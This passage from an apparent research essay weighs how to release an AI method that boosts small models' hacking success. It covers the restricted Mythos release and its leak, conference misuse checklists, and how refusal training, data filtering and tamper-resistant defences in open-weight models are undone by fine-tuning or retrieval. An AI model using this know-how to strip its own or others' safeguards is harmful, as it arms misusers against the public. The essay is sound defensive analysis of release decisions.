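On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders instead of the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) were most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into working components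 of an attack and combine them into a complete one, rather than its skill at finding flaws. By the same reasoning, a verifier that recognises flawed code is less dangerous than one that scores working attacks.

Anthropic published details of some flaws that maintainers had already repaired. For many others it published only a cryptographic hash, a short string that is computed from a document but does not reveal its contents. Once Anthropic releases the full document, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that Anthropic had written it by April. This removes one disadvantage of delaying publication, because researchers can prove later that they had a result first. But a hash cannot prove that the result is correct, so reviewers would still need to see the withheld material.

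The defenders used their head start. Within about two weeks of the announcement, Mozilla said it had used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). But the same article cites a Bloomberg report that a handful of outsiders got around the restriction on the day of the announcement and were still using the model two weeks later, though not for cyberattacks. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. The formula above also implies that a leak is likely, since a restriction with 2,000 approved people and the same invented rates has only a 12% chance of lasting one month.

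On 9 June, nine weeks after the restricted release, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026), separate AI systems detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Vetted defenders got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the hacking safeguards. The public therefore got most of the model's abilities in June, but people still had to apply for access to the ones that had prompted the restriction.

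That division has lasted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current model as available only to vetted organisations, although it is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2. Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join the vetted group, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, and in October it opened applications for three levels of access. OpenAI similarly planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit the strongest hacking abilities at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

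The restriction did not stop others from getting similar abilities. About five months after the April announcement, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which built complete exploits nearly as often as the restricted model in Anthropic's own tests. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that by late August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Five months is enough time to repair many flaws in a browser whose maker can update it for everyone, but it is much less useful to a hospital that has not installed last year's patches.

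The main difference from the group's case is that Anthropic controls the servers its model runs on, so it can filter requests, keep records for 30 days and cut off a user. Three days after the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic suspended all access to both new models under a US government directive, and later restored it. The group could do none of this if it gave approved users a copy of its verifier. It would have similar control only if it ran the verifier itself, which is affordable for a model that fits on one machine. It cannot control the selection rule this way, because people can use the rule as soon as they have read it.

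### The cryptography findings

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery, but they gave the public enough to act on by saying that the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses. Both companies are moving their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

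Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use. It is sensible to publish a weakness in full when nobody depends on the broken system, and to withhold the details when many people do.

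Withholding the details also left outsiders unable to judge how serious the weaknesses were. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but the first official announcement, on 2 December, set off a dramatic fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography (Reuters, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, The Jerusalem Post). The restriction also may not hold for long, because two companies found weaknesses separately within months and others now know there is something to find.

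Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that cryptography is strong because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it. Slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries, because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded the encryption company Duality Technologies and so benefits commercially when people trust cryptography, but the argument does not depend on that interest.

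The joint statement cites Goldwasser's argument and does not mention a pause in research. A day later, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the government had asked the companies to pause this work, partly because it feared China could steal it, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. Unnamed sources then told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency. The sources also said the NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at significant findings.

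Goldwasser is right to treat research and disclosure as separate decisions. If the companies had never looked for the weaknesses, they could not have warned anyone, and an adversary might have found them first. But research also creates something to steal, and VandeHei's report suggests that officials took this risk seriously even at companies with large security teams. A university that trains a dangerous verifier and keeps it private must also protect it. The point about containment applies to careful disclosure too. If others will soon make the same discovery, withholding the details provides only a short delay, which is worthwhile only if defenders can use it.

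In cryptography they can, because a replacement exists and organisations can set a date for adopting it. But no update would protect the public from a somewhat better small model, so delaying the general selection rule "until defenders are ready" would mean delaying it forever. The flaw-finding verifier falls in between, because maintainers can repair the flaws it finds in their current code, but it will find others in the code they write later.

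### Decisions for the two versions

The group should publish the general version's description and code together, a few weeks after sending both to the main evaluators of open models. Holding back the code would delay a competent misuser by about a day and make it harder for other researchers to check whether the gain is real. Requiring people to apply for access would achieve even less, because any approved reader could pass on the whole rule in a paragraph.

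The verifier in the flaw-finding version justifies more caution because it would take weeks to rebuild and lets someone with one machine search 100 programs in the time a few would otherwise take. Defenders also need this part most. The group can help many of them by running it on widely used open-source software and sending the reports to the maintainers. Ninety days is a reasonable first period for the restriction. That gives maintainers time to make repairs, and with r at 10% and ten people handling the verifier, the restriction has about a 70% chance of lasting that long.

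| | General selection rule | Rule with flaw-finding verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Description and scores | Publish, after a few weeks' notice to evaluators | Publish, including the rate of false alarms |
| General code | Publish with the description | Publish without the verifier |
| Verifier | None to release | Keep on the group's server, send reports to maintainers and review after 90 days |
| Logs of harmful test runs | Show to reviewers on request | Show to reviewers on request, and exclude unrepaired flaws |
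| Reason to restrict more | The rule lets a leading open model build exploits it could not build before | The verifier also helps to build working attacks |
| Reason to restrict less | Not needed | An equally accurate verifier becomes public |

At the 90-day review, the group should check how many of the reported flaws the maintainers have repaired. If they have repaired most, the verifier is less useful against those programs and the case for releasing it is stronger. If they have repaired few, another 90 days will help only if the group can find out why. Volunteer maintainers, for example, may need someone to write the patches. If a copy leaks in the meantime, the group should tell the maintainers that day and give security teams the verifier soon afterwards, because attackers may already have it.

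## What conferences ask authors to declare, and what authors answer

The hypothetical university group has to declare what harm its selection rule might do in order to present the rule at a leading AI conference. Conferences usually collect this declaration on a form that reviewers read alongside the paper. The group's measurements would fit well on this form, but its current wording lets researchers who submit inference-time methods say almost nothing about possible harm.

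### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects papers submitted without its checklist. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (Valluri, Nguyen and Grover, 2026) reprints the 2026 version in full. Authors answer 16 questions with "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and justify each answer in a sentence or two. Reviewers see the answers, and NeurIPS publishes them with the final paper. A "No" or "N/A" is generally not grounds for rejection.

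Under item 10, on broader impacts, authors state whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects the work could have on society, and those who answer "No" or "N/A" must explain why. Under the guidance, authors should point out any direct path to a harmful application. In its examples, an author who improves the quality of generative models could reasonably mention deepfakes, but one who invents "a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks" need not mention that people could use it to train deepfake models faster.

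The group's rule for choosing among ten attempts resembles both examples. It is generic, like the exempted algorithm, which suggests that the group need not discuss misuse. But it also improves the quality of a model's output, which is the reason for mentioning deepfakes in the other example. The exempted algorithm only speeds up something people could already do, whereas the selection rule makes a model succeed at tasks it used to fail. The group should therefore treat its rule like the better generative model, but nothing requires this, and an author in a hurry will prefer the exemption.

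Item 11 concerns safeguards for releasing "data or models that have a high risk for misuse", such as language models, image generators and scraped datasets. A selection rule is neither data nor a model, so "N/A" would be the literally correct answer even if the rule let a leading open model build exploits it could not build before. The item covers risks from releasing new data or models, but an inference-time method changes what people can do with models they already have. The flaw-finding version of the group's method would fall under item 11 because its trained verifier is a model.

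The conference's code of ethics is broader. In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) expects researchers to consider foreseeable misuse of their "technology" and to disclose whether their "approach" could facilitate fraud or other harmful deception, and both words cover methods. NeurIPS can reject a paper that violates the code, or revoke its publication later. But authors confirm that they have followed the whole code with a single answer on the checklist, and Valluri and colleagues justify theirs only by saying they believe they did. The handbook uses the term "dual-use" only for models that need safeguards on release.

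NeurIPS also wants other researchers to be able to reproduce a result, but its rules let authors withhold some material. A paper that introduces a new algorithm must make clear how to reproduce it, but reviewers cannot reject a paper for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution. Researchers who introduce a new model may limit access to it, for example to registered users. The group could therefore keep its verifier on its own server without breaking the rules. It could also show reviewers its logs of successful hacking runs, because they must treat submitted code and data as confidential, although the logs could still leak.

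University ethics boards do little to fill the gap. Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) point out in *Thorny Roses* that ethical review focuses on how a study affects individuals rather than society. A method tested only on benchmarks has no human participants, so a board with the usual remit has nothing to examine.

### ACL and ICML

Conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) use a similar form. Their shared reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, based it largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist. Authors must fill in the form and discuss any potential positive or negative societal impacts in the paper itself. NeurIPS is more lenient, since it requires no broader impacts section and lets authors put the discussion anywhere in the paper.

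ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that completed checklists would appear as appendices to accepted papers at EMNLP 2025 and later ACL conferences. Publishing the checklists makes careless answers easier to spot, but it does not add a question about methods that improve existing models.

ICML, another large machine-learning conference, has required papers to include an impact statement since 2024. Its 2024 and 2025 instructions included a stock sentence for authors who thought their work had only the usual consequences of advancing machine learning. Almost any paper on an inference-time method could have used that sentence.

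### Answers from six papers

Six papers from 2026 illustrate a range of arguments that authors make about misuse, but they cannot show how common each argument is. Four of the papers include the NeurIPS checklist.

Valluri and colleagues make reasoning models respond faster by having them draft an answer while they are still reasoning. When the reasoning is complete, the model checks the draft and keeps the longest opening stretch that still fits. This cut waiting times by up to 24.1% without lowering the quality of the answers. On safeguards, they write that the work has "low risk of misuse, as it is an inference-time optimization".

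The conclusion is probably right, but the reason is wrong. Prompt refinement is also an inference-time method, and it helped a small model more than any other technique in Wei and colleagues' hacking tests. A better reason is that the faster method leaves each attempt's chance of success unchanged. A misuser could still use the time saved to make more attempts. At the maximum speed-up, 13 attempts take as long as ten did before. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success rises from 18% to 23%. The gain is smaller for someone who already runs many attempts at once, because the method runs some of the computation at the same time as the reasoning but does not reduce the total.

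*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) presents a sampler that draws a pool of candidate answers from a model and picks several that are likely under the model but differ in meaning. The authors describe the work as foundational and say it adds no societal risks "beyond those of the underlying base models".

Their mathematics results support them. With ten answers per grade-school problem, ordinary sampling produced at least one correct answer 92.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the new sampler. Variety helped more with ambiguous database questions, where the new sampler found more of the valid interpretations than other methods did at similar precision.

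However, their argument is too broad to hold in general. It implies that no method that selects among finished attempts can add risk, because the base model could have written whatever the method returns. Yet good selection raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy by more than 20 points in Suvarna and colleagues' command-line tests. Accuracy is also an incomplete test of a sampler meant to produce variety. A spammer who wants thousands of messages that do not look alike might benefit from the sampler even if no single message improved.

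*HCInfer* (Xu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2026) restores some of the accuracy that models lose when users compress them to fit on a home machine. The graphics card runs the compressed model while the main processor calculates corrections. The authors ran a 30-billion-parameter model on a gaming card with 24 GB of memory, too little for the uncompressed version. With the corrections, the model scored 2.3% to 5.2% higher than the best compressed version on three benchmarks. The authors foresee no particular societal impacts and claim a "neutral risk impact", reasoning that the system does not change what available models can do.

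That holds only in comparison with the uncompressed model on a large machine. Someone with one gaming card has to choose between a compressed model, which is less accurate, and an uncompressed one, which runs slowly because the computer keeps moving its weights in and out of the card. HCInfer is more accurate than the compressed model and, in the tests, ran 1.9 to 2.8 times as fast as the uncompressed one. The improvement is modest, so the risk may well be low, but the system is not neutral for the people most likely to use it.

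Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning*, give the frankest of the four checklist answers. They blend the weights of a model that reasons at length with those of a more concise one. This needs no training, but it changes the weights, so it is not strictly an inference-time method. They answer "No" to the question about broader impacts and call the missing discussion of dual use "a notable omission". They write that cheaper reasoning could lower the barrier to misuse, for example by making deceptive content cheaper to produce.

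Their results suggest the concern is reasonable. On six mathematics benchmarks, their best 1.5-billion-parameter blend averaged 48.8%, compared with 47.3% for the original reasoning model, and used 2,126 tokens per answer instead of 5,276. A user could therefore make about 25 attempts with the tokens previously needed for ten. If the same reduction in tokens applied to a task with a 2% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success would rise from 18% to 40%. A paper on efficiency can therefore help a misuser more than one that raises accuracy by a few points. However, running a small model at home already costs so little that the reduction matters mainly for tasks where success is rare or each attempt is long.

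Two papers on training small models voluntarily discuss misuse in their impact statements. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entropy*, acknowledge that "stronger reasoning models can be dual-use" and recommend safety evaluations, monitoring for misuse and access controls in sensitive settings. They also plan to release their code. A company that hosts a model could follow their advice, but nobody can monitor a person who trains and runs one at home. Cersosimo (2026), in *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models*, writes that the qualities that make compact local models attractive "also lower barriers to misuse". The paper's safeguards, such as validating outputs and auditing for bias, protect users from a model's mistakes but would not hinder someone who intends to misuse it.

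The experiments in all six papers cover ordinary tasks such as mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions. They don't test either the reassuring answers or the worried ones, so a reviewer would have no figures with which to challenge them.

### What language researchers say in surveys

Surveys suggest that many researchers take dual use seriously in principle and do less about it in practice. Kaffee and colleagues surveyed people who work on language technology between April and June 2022, recruiting them through Twitter, mailing lists and Reddit. Of 256 people who started, 48 finished. Among those 48:

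- 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research.
- 46% thought about it often or always.
- 37.5% felt positive about the support they got from their institutions.

In response, 31.8% of respondents said they take no steps to prevent misuse of their work. The most common precaution, at 22.7%, was to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse, although respondents did not explain how they judged this. This precaution would do little for the hypothetical group, because a general selection rule is not tied to a particular task.

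Respondents also rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how vulnerable their own tasks were to misuse. Applications of language technology averaged 4.3 and text generation 3.8. Machine learning for language processing, the category closest to inference-time methods, averaged 3.2. Some of these averages may be based on as few as three answers.

With 48 respondents, chance could shift the main percentages by 12 to 14 points in either direction. People who care about dual use were also probably more likely to finish a survey about it, so the true level of concern may be lower. Nearly all respondents worked in Europe or North America.

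In 2024 the ACL's executive board asked its special interest groups to report on dual use in their fields. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg, 2025) reports a survey of the text generation group. The survey received 23 replies from a mailing list of 400 to 500 people, and van Miltenburg says the replies are presumably not representative. Respondents mentioned manipulation, disinformation and scams, and some proposed requiring authors to think about dual use in their papers.

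Two respondents saw no point in the survey. One compared the question to asking about the potential harms of matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink. Van Miltenburg replies that academics have a privileged position and should ask how their work affects society. The hammer comparison has some merit against statements that only list conceivable misuses, because such a list for a general method would never end. It is a much weaker objection to measuring a specific risk, since the group can test how much its selection rule improves a model's performance on hacking exercises.

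### Whether the statements change anything

There are good reasons to regard these statements as a formality. Valluri and colleagues left in the template's instructions, including the line telling authors to delete them. Yu and colleagues' answer encourages "authors" to add a section on broader impacts, as a reviewer's note might, but their paper has no such section. These lapses suggest that nobody read the forms closely, though they don't prove that the researchers ignored the risks.

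Authors' answers also tend not to depend on their results. "It is an inference-time optimization" would be equally true of a method that doubled a model's success at break-ins, and the impact statement in Rainone and colleagues' tool-use paper would have suited a much larger gain. A fluent paragraph about misuse is now weak evidence that its authors thought about the risks, because Hashemi and colleagues easily got language models to write plausible misuse proposals from ordinary papers.

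There is less evidence that statements change behaviour. On their form, Yu and colleagues did disclose to readers a risk that the rest of their paper left out. Kaffee and colleagues found that respondents considered misuse most while developing ideas and writing, and much less after submission. Mandatory ethics statements may explain some of the attention during writing, but the survey has no earlier figures for comparison.

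The diverse-sampling paper thanks anonymous reviewers for suggesting another method to compare against and for requesting a numerical check of a theoretical bound, which led to a sharper bound. Authors evidently do extra work when reviewers make a specific request. A general question about societal impact gets a sentence in reply, but a reviewer who asked for ten attempts at each of a few dozen public hacking exercises might get them.

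NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its review process, so it could test whether specific questions work better than the present forms. It could ask half the authors who submit papers on inference-time methods whether their method improves models that people have already downloaded, and by how much on a security proxy, then count how many authors in each half ran such a test. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to believe that the present forms make little difference for inference-time methods and that specific questions would probably do better.

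### A statement for the invented example

The group should answer "Yes" to item 10 of the NeurIPS form and refer to a short statement in the paper. It can truthfully answer "N/A" to item 11 for the general selection rule, but should answer "Yes" for the flaw-finding version and describe the restrictions on the verifier.

The statement should give results that someone else could check, including the comparison with a selection rule that was already public. It should also name the harmful uses that the group did not test, so that readers do not mistake silence for reassurance. Using the invented figures from earlier sections, it could read:

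> This method helps programmers who must keep their code private. It raises a 9-billion-parameter open-weight model's score on programming tasks from 30% to 45% by choosing among ten attempts. Ten attempts take about seven minutes on a home computer and cost less than one US cent in electricity. On public hacking exercises, the model succeeds 2% of the time with one attempt, 9% with ten attempts and an existing selection rule, and 14% with this method. The gain disappears if the target blocks repeated attempts. A large open model improves from 40% to 42%. The authors did not test fraud or persuasion. They are releasing the description and code together, three weeks after notifying evaluators, and will show logs of successful hacking runs only to reviewers.

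## Safeguards built into the model

The hypothetical university group's method does not change a model's weights, so any safeguard the developer trained into them remains when the method runs. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training text so that the model lacks the knowledge to help with such requests. Tamper-resistant training is meant to stop users from undoing a safeguard by retraining the model. Better reasoning affects each of these safeguards differently. A user at home can also apply the method to a copy that someone has already altered.

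### Refusal training

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Refusal training comes later, when developers typically fine-tune the model on examples of good responses, including refusals, and then use reinforcement learning to reward responses that people prefer. The model learns to decline some requests but keeps the knowledge and skills it would need to answer them.

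An open-weight model has no provider to back up its refusals with monitoring. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that slight changes to the weights remove the refusals. Many users would not have to make these changes themselves. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

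In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how well refusals hold up after tampering in 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They scored responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for complying and for giving more specific and convincing answers. After tampering, every model scored above 0.74 while keeping at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no extra defences reached 0.86 to 0.90. One of them, Mistral-7B-Instruct, had scored 0.64 before tampering.

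After tampering, the Llama models trained to follow instructions gave more harmful answers than the raw versions. Hossain and colleagues found similar refusal rates in both and attributed the difference in harmfulness to the instruction-trained versions' better answers. Once a model no longer refuses, the quality of its answers limits the harm it can do, and an inference-time method improves that quality. Refusal training therefore offers no protection when someone runs the group's method on a tampered copy. On an untampered copy, the method might change how often the model refuses, so the group should count refusals both with the method running and for single answers.

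### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested data filtering on models close in size to the group's. The team, from the research organisation EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, wanted models that knew little about biological threats but were otherwise normal. Its full pipeline had two steps:

1. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to threats. About 92% of documents had too few of these terms to raise concern and went straight into the training data.
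2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, read the rest and removed those it judged to contain the unwanted knowledge. A leaflet about covering your mouth when you cough might mention pathogens, for example, but the classifier should let it through.

Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computing as training. The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on unfiltered data. Another was trained with a stronger filter, which skipped the second step and removed every document the blocklist caught, 8% to 9% of the total. For a third, the team used the classifier only in the last part of training.

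The main test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on harmless knowledge related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on it, so the team removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. The team also made a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Their scores on general knowledge, reading and common sense did not drop noticeably, though the filters also removed a lot of harmless text, and standard benchmarks might miss some of the effects.

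O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. Further training on unrelated text did not weaken the filtering, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material.

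Running 10,000 steps costs little. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost roughly $150 at the hourly rate Wei and colleagues paid for a slightly older chip. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They suggest that good training data may be the real obstacle, since the WMDP question sets and documents cost more than $200,000 to make. However, nobody knows how much data a misuser would need, or how good it would have to be.

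Filtering should remain effective against voting and repeated sampling because of Zhao and colleagues' limit on what a model can answer without the relevant facts. Ten random guesses at a question with four options include the right answer 94% of the time, but a user who cannot tell which guess is right has only a 25% chance of picking the right answer. With 1,000 plausible answers, ten guesses include the right one at most 1% of the time, and checking each guess in a laboratory could take days.

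That conclusion is theoretical, because O'Brien and colleagues tested special prompts and retraining but not voting, long reasoning or selection. They also gave their models no instruction training and stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, so the models were weaker than other open models of their size. A stronger model that reasons well might use related facts that the filter left in to work out some of what it removed. The group could test this at little expense, since the filtered and unfiltered models are public. If ten attempts and a vote raised the unfiltered model's score on WMDP-Bio but left the filtered model at chance, that would be direct evidence that the safeguard holds.

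In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents was much less effective, with performance matching an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. One model trained on the word- and phrase-filtered data described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria", and these models scored near chance on two medical exams.

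These ratios measure compute-equivalent loss, the reverse of compute-equivalent gain. Davidson and colleagues calculated a 26-fold gain for mathematics. An equally large gain in medicine would nearly cancel the effect of removing documents but barely reduce the effect of removing words and phrases. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that factual knowledge would improve far less than mathematics did.

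Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. This is encouraging for a 9-billion-parameter model, although a model of that size is five times larger than any Rathi and Radford trained. Removing words and phrases also made it easier to teach the model to refuse medical questions. When whole documents were removed instead, the same refusal training made the model decline ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

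Filtering training data depends on finding the dangerous text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative that confines the unwanted knowledge to certain weights during training, so that developers can delete those weights afterwards. Such methods have worked even when only half of the harmful examples were labeled as harmful, which is too few for filtering. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier can still work if developers set it to remove more text and train the model for longer, though the model loses some useful knowledge.

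The biggest limitation for the group's decision is that filtering cannot be applied to a model after pretraining, so someone who wants an unfiltered 9-billion-parameter model can keep using one that is already public. Developers have also been slow to report filtering. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of the most downloaded language model from each of ten organisations, all released in 2025. The documentation for six models described some curation of training data for safety, a few in only one to three sentences. Some of those descriptions concerned later training, not pretraining. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described removing personal data and sexual content from that model's pretraining text, but left filters for individual harms to future work.

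### When the missing knowledge is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even then, but no combination of safeguards worked when the testers both retrained the models and provided the abstract.

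A scaffold with a search tool could therefore undo much of the filtering without changing the model's weights, but the group's selection rule could not. If the group added search to its method, it would need to repeat its tests with search turned on, using harmless documents on a subject the model knows little about.

O'Brien and colleagues reply in a footnote that the model would add little for a person who can search for the information. That is convincing when the fact is in one abstract, but less so when the answer is spread over dozens of technical papers that a novice cannot follow. In the study by Scale AI and SecureBio, novices gained a lot from AI beyond what they could find online, but they used large hosted models, whose advantage may have come from information learned in training.

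A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may also be worse at searching for information about it. Casper and colleagues note that human experts find answers online more effectively than other people, and that the same may be true of language models, but they know of no direct test on large ones. If it is true, filtering would still slow down a model with a search tool, because the model would be less able to choose search terms and identify reliable sources. A filtered model can still use information supplied by the user, which weakens the safeguard but helps honest users. For example, a medical student can give the model a textbook chapter and get useful help with it.

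### Tamper-resistant training

Developers can also try to make a finished model hard to retrain for harmful purposes. One approach, RepNoise, pushes the model's internal representation of harmful material towards random noise, leaving less for an attacker to recover. Another, TAR, begins in a similar way and then simulates attacks during training, adjusting the weights until the simulated attacker makes little progress. In its developers' tests, TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps of retraining.

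Independent tests have been much less favourable. Qi and colleagues repeated some of the original tests of both methods five times each, changing almost nothing between runs except for chance variation. In some runs, the model with RepNoise ended up almost as harmful as the unprotected one. TAR also failed in some runs. The original developers had reported real results, but someone misusing a model can try several times and needs to succeed only once. Qi and colleagues recommend limiting claims as makers of safes do. One rating, for example, means only that a safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

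Other testers reached similar conclusions. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report resistance to thousands of steps or more, while the best result that outsiders have confirmed is several hundred. A paper listed by MATS, a research training programme, found that 16 steps could undo leading methods of "unlearning", which try to erase specific knowledge from a finished model. Hossain and colleagues compared several protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including one with TAR and one with CRL, which is related to circuit breaking:

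| Version | Worst harmfulness score after tampering | General knowledge and reasoning before tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.88 | about 45% |
| CRL | 0.87 | about 45% |
| TAR | 0.76 | about 18% |

TAR gave some protection but badly damaged the model, which lost 27 points. Eight of those points were lost to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers. Both honest users and misusers would choose a different model.

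Some of these defences may still help against accidents. Companies that fine-tune a model on harmless data can accidentally weaken its refusals, and CRL reduced this effect. A carefully tuned defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 against a much weaker attack than the one in the main tests. Neither defence made much difference against the full-strength attacks.

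The cost of training an equivalent model from scratch also limits what tamper resistance can achieve. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that tamper resistance matters only until that cost falls below the cost of removing the safeguard. The limit is low for small models. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so one of the *Deep Ignorance* models would take about 16,000 hours on a chip that performs 400 trillion calculations a second, or around $70,000 at the rate used above. In practice the limit is even lower, because a misuser can download an equally good unprotected model for free.

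All these tests measured resistance to deliberate changes, mostly retraining. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 ICML paper, argues that testing safeguards only against retraining is incomplete, because people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights. The group's method was not designed to defeat safeguards, but developers should include methods like it in their tests, because a better selection rule can still improve a skill that tamper-resistant training leaves intact.

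### Rare knowledge and ordinary skills

Filtering works best when a harm depends on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues contrast such knowledge with "propensities", such as a tendency to write abusive text, which a model can learn from almost any part of its training data. Two other teams had filtered toxic and harmful text from training data and found that, after safety training, their models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. A model may need to be trained on some abusive text to recognise abuse. The distinction between knowledge and propensities fits the results so far, but it is still a hypothesis. For instance, Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's filtering of biological material made little difference in gpt-oss, and too few details have been published to show why.

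None of these studies tested filtering against fraud, political persuasion or hacking, and there are good reasons to expect it to be less effective there. A model that can write a polite payment reminder can also write a false one. The EvilTokens fraud service extracts payment details from emails, which accounts departments also do routinely. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the most persuasive instruction was to use facts and evidence, and no developer would remove that ability.

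A filter could remove detailed accounts of particular hacking attacks, but a model that repairs code has to understand how code fails. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence as an open problem for filtering. Removing rare knowledge would probably not have stopped the attackers who used the Cairn scaffold, since they relied mostly on well-known weaknesses.

Filtering training data is likely to be a weak safeguard in areas where the group's method helps most, including much hacking. It is likely to work best where the method adds little, such as on tasks that require facts the model lacks. Filtering out biological material is therefore useful, but the group cannot rely on it to protect against the harms its method is most likely to increase.

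### Open problems that matter for small models

Casper and colleagues set out 16 open technical challenges in managing the risks of open-weight models. Seven matter particularly for small models that people improve at home:

| Challenge | Why it matters for small models |
|---|---|
| How well filtering works for different harms | Fraud and simple hacking are among the likeliest misuses, and filtering is largely untested on them |
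| Extending filtering to other languages, media and model sizes | Models that learn more from each example may need more thorough filtering |
| How abilities emerge from harmless data | Better reasoning might let a model infer what a filter removed |
| Making unlearning harder to undo | Retraining a small model is cheap |
| Stopping models from using harmful text they retrieve | A scaffold with search can supply what filtering took out |
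| Choosing which modifications to test for the worst case | A method published after release can make earlier results too optimistic |
| Testing thousands of models | The leaderboard that Puri used for RAND listed more than 5,000 |

The challenge about worst-case tests is the closest to the group's situation. Casper and colleagues warn of "capability overhangs", abilities that a model has but that default tests do not reveal, and name iterative reasoning as one way to bring them out. Their example is s1, but Wu's later analysis makes it a weak one, and Wei and colleagues' hacking agent is a better example.

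Very few developers look for such overhangs. OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only one of the ten models in the documentation check whose developer reported testing it after deliberate tampering. UK AI Security Institute researchers rate careful curation of training data and audits with full access to the weights as the two most important techniques for open models. The institute helped produce *Deep Ignorance*, so it is not a neutral judge of filtering, but the case for audits does not depend on that study. An auditor with full access could run the group's method on an altered copy of a model, as a misuser might, and measure both effects together.

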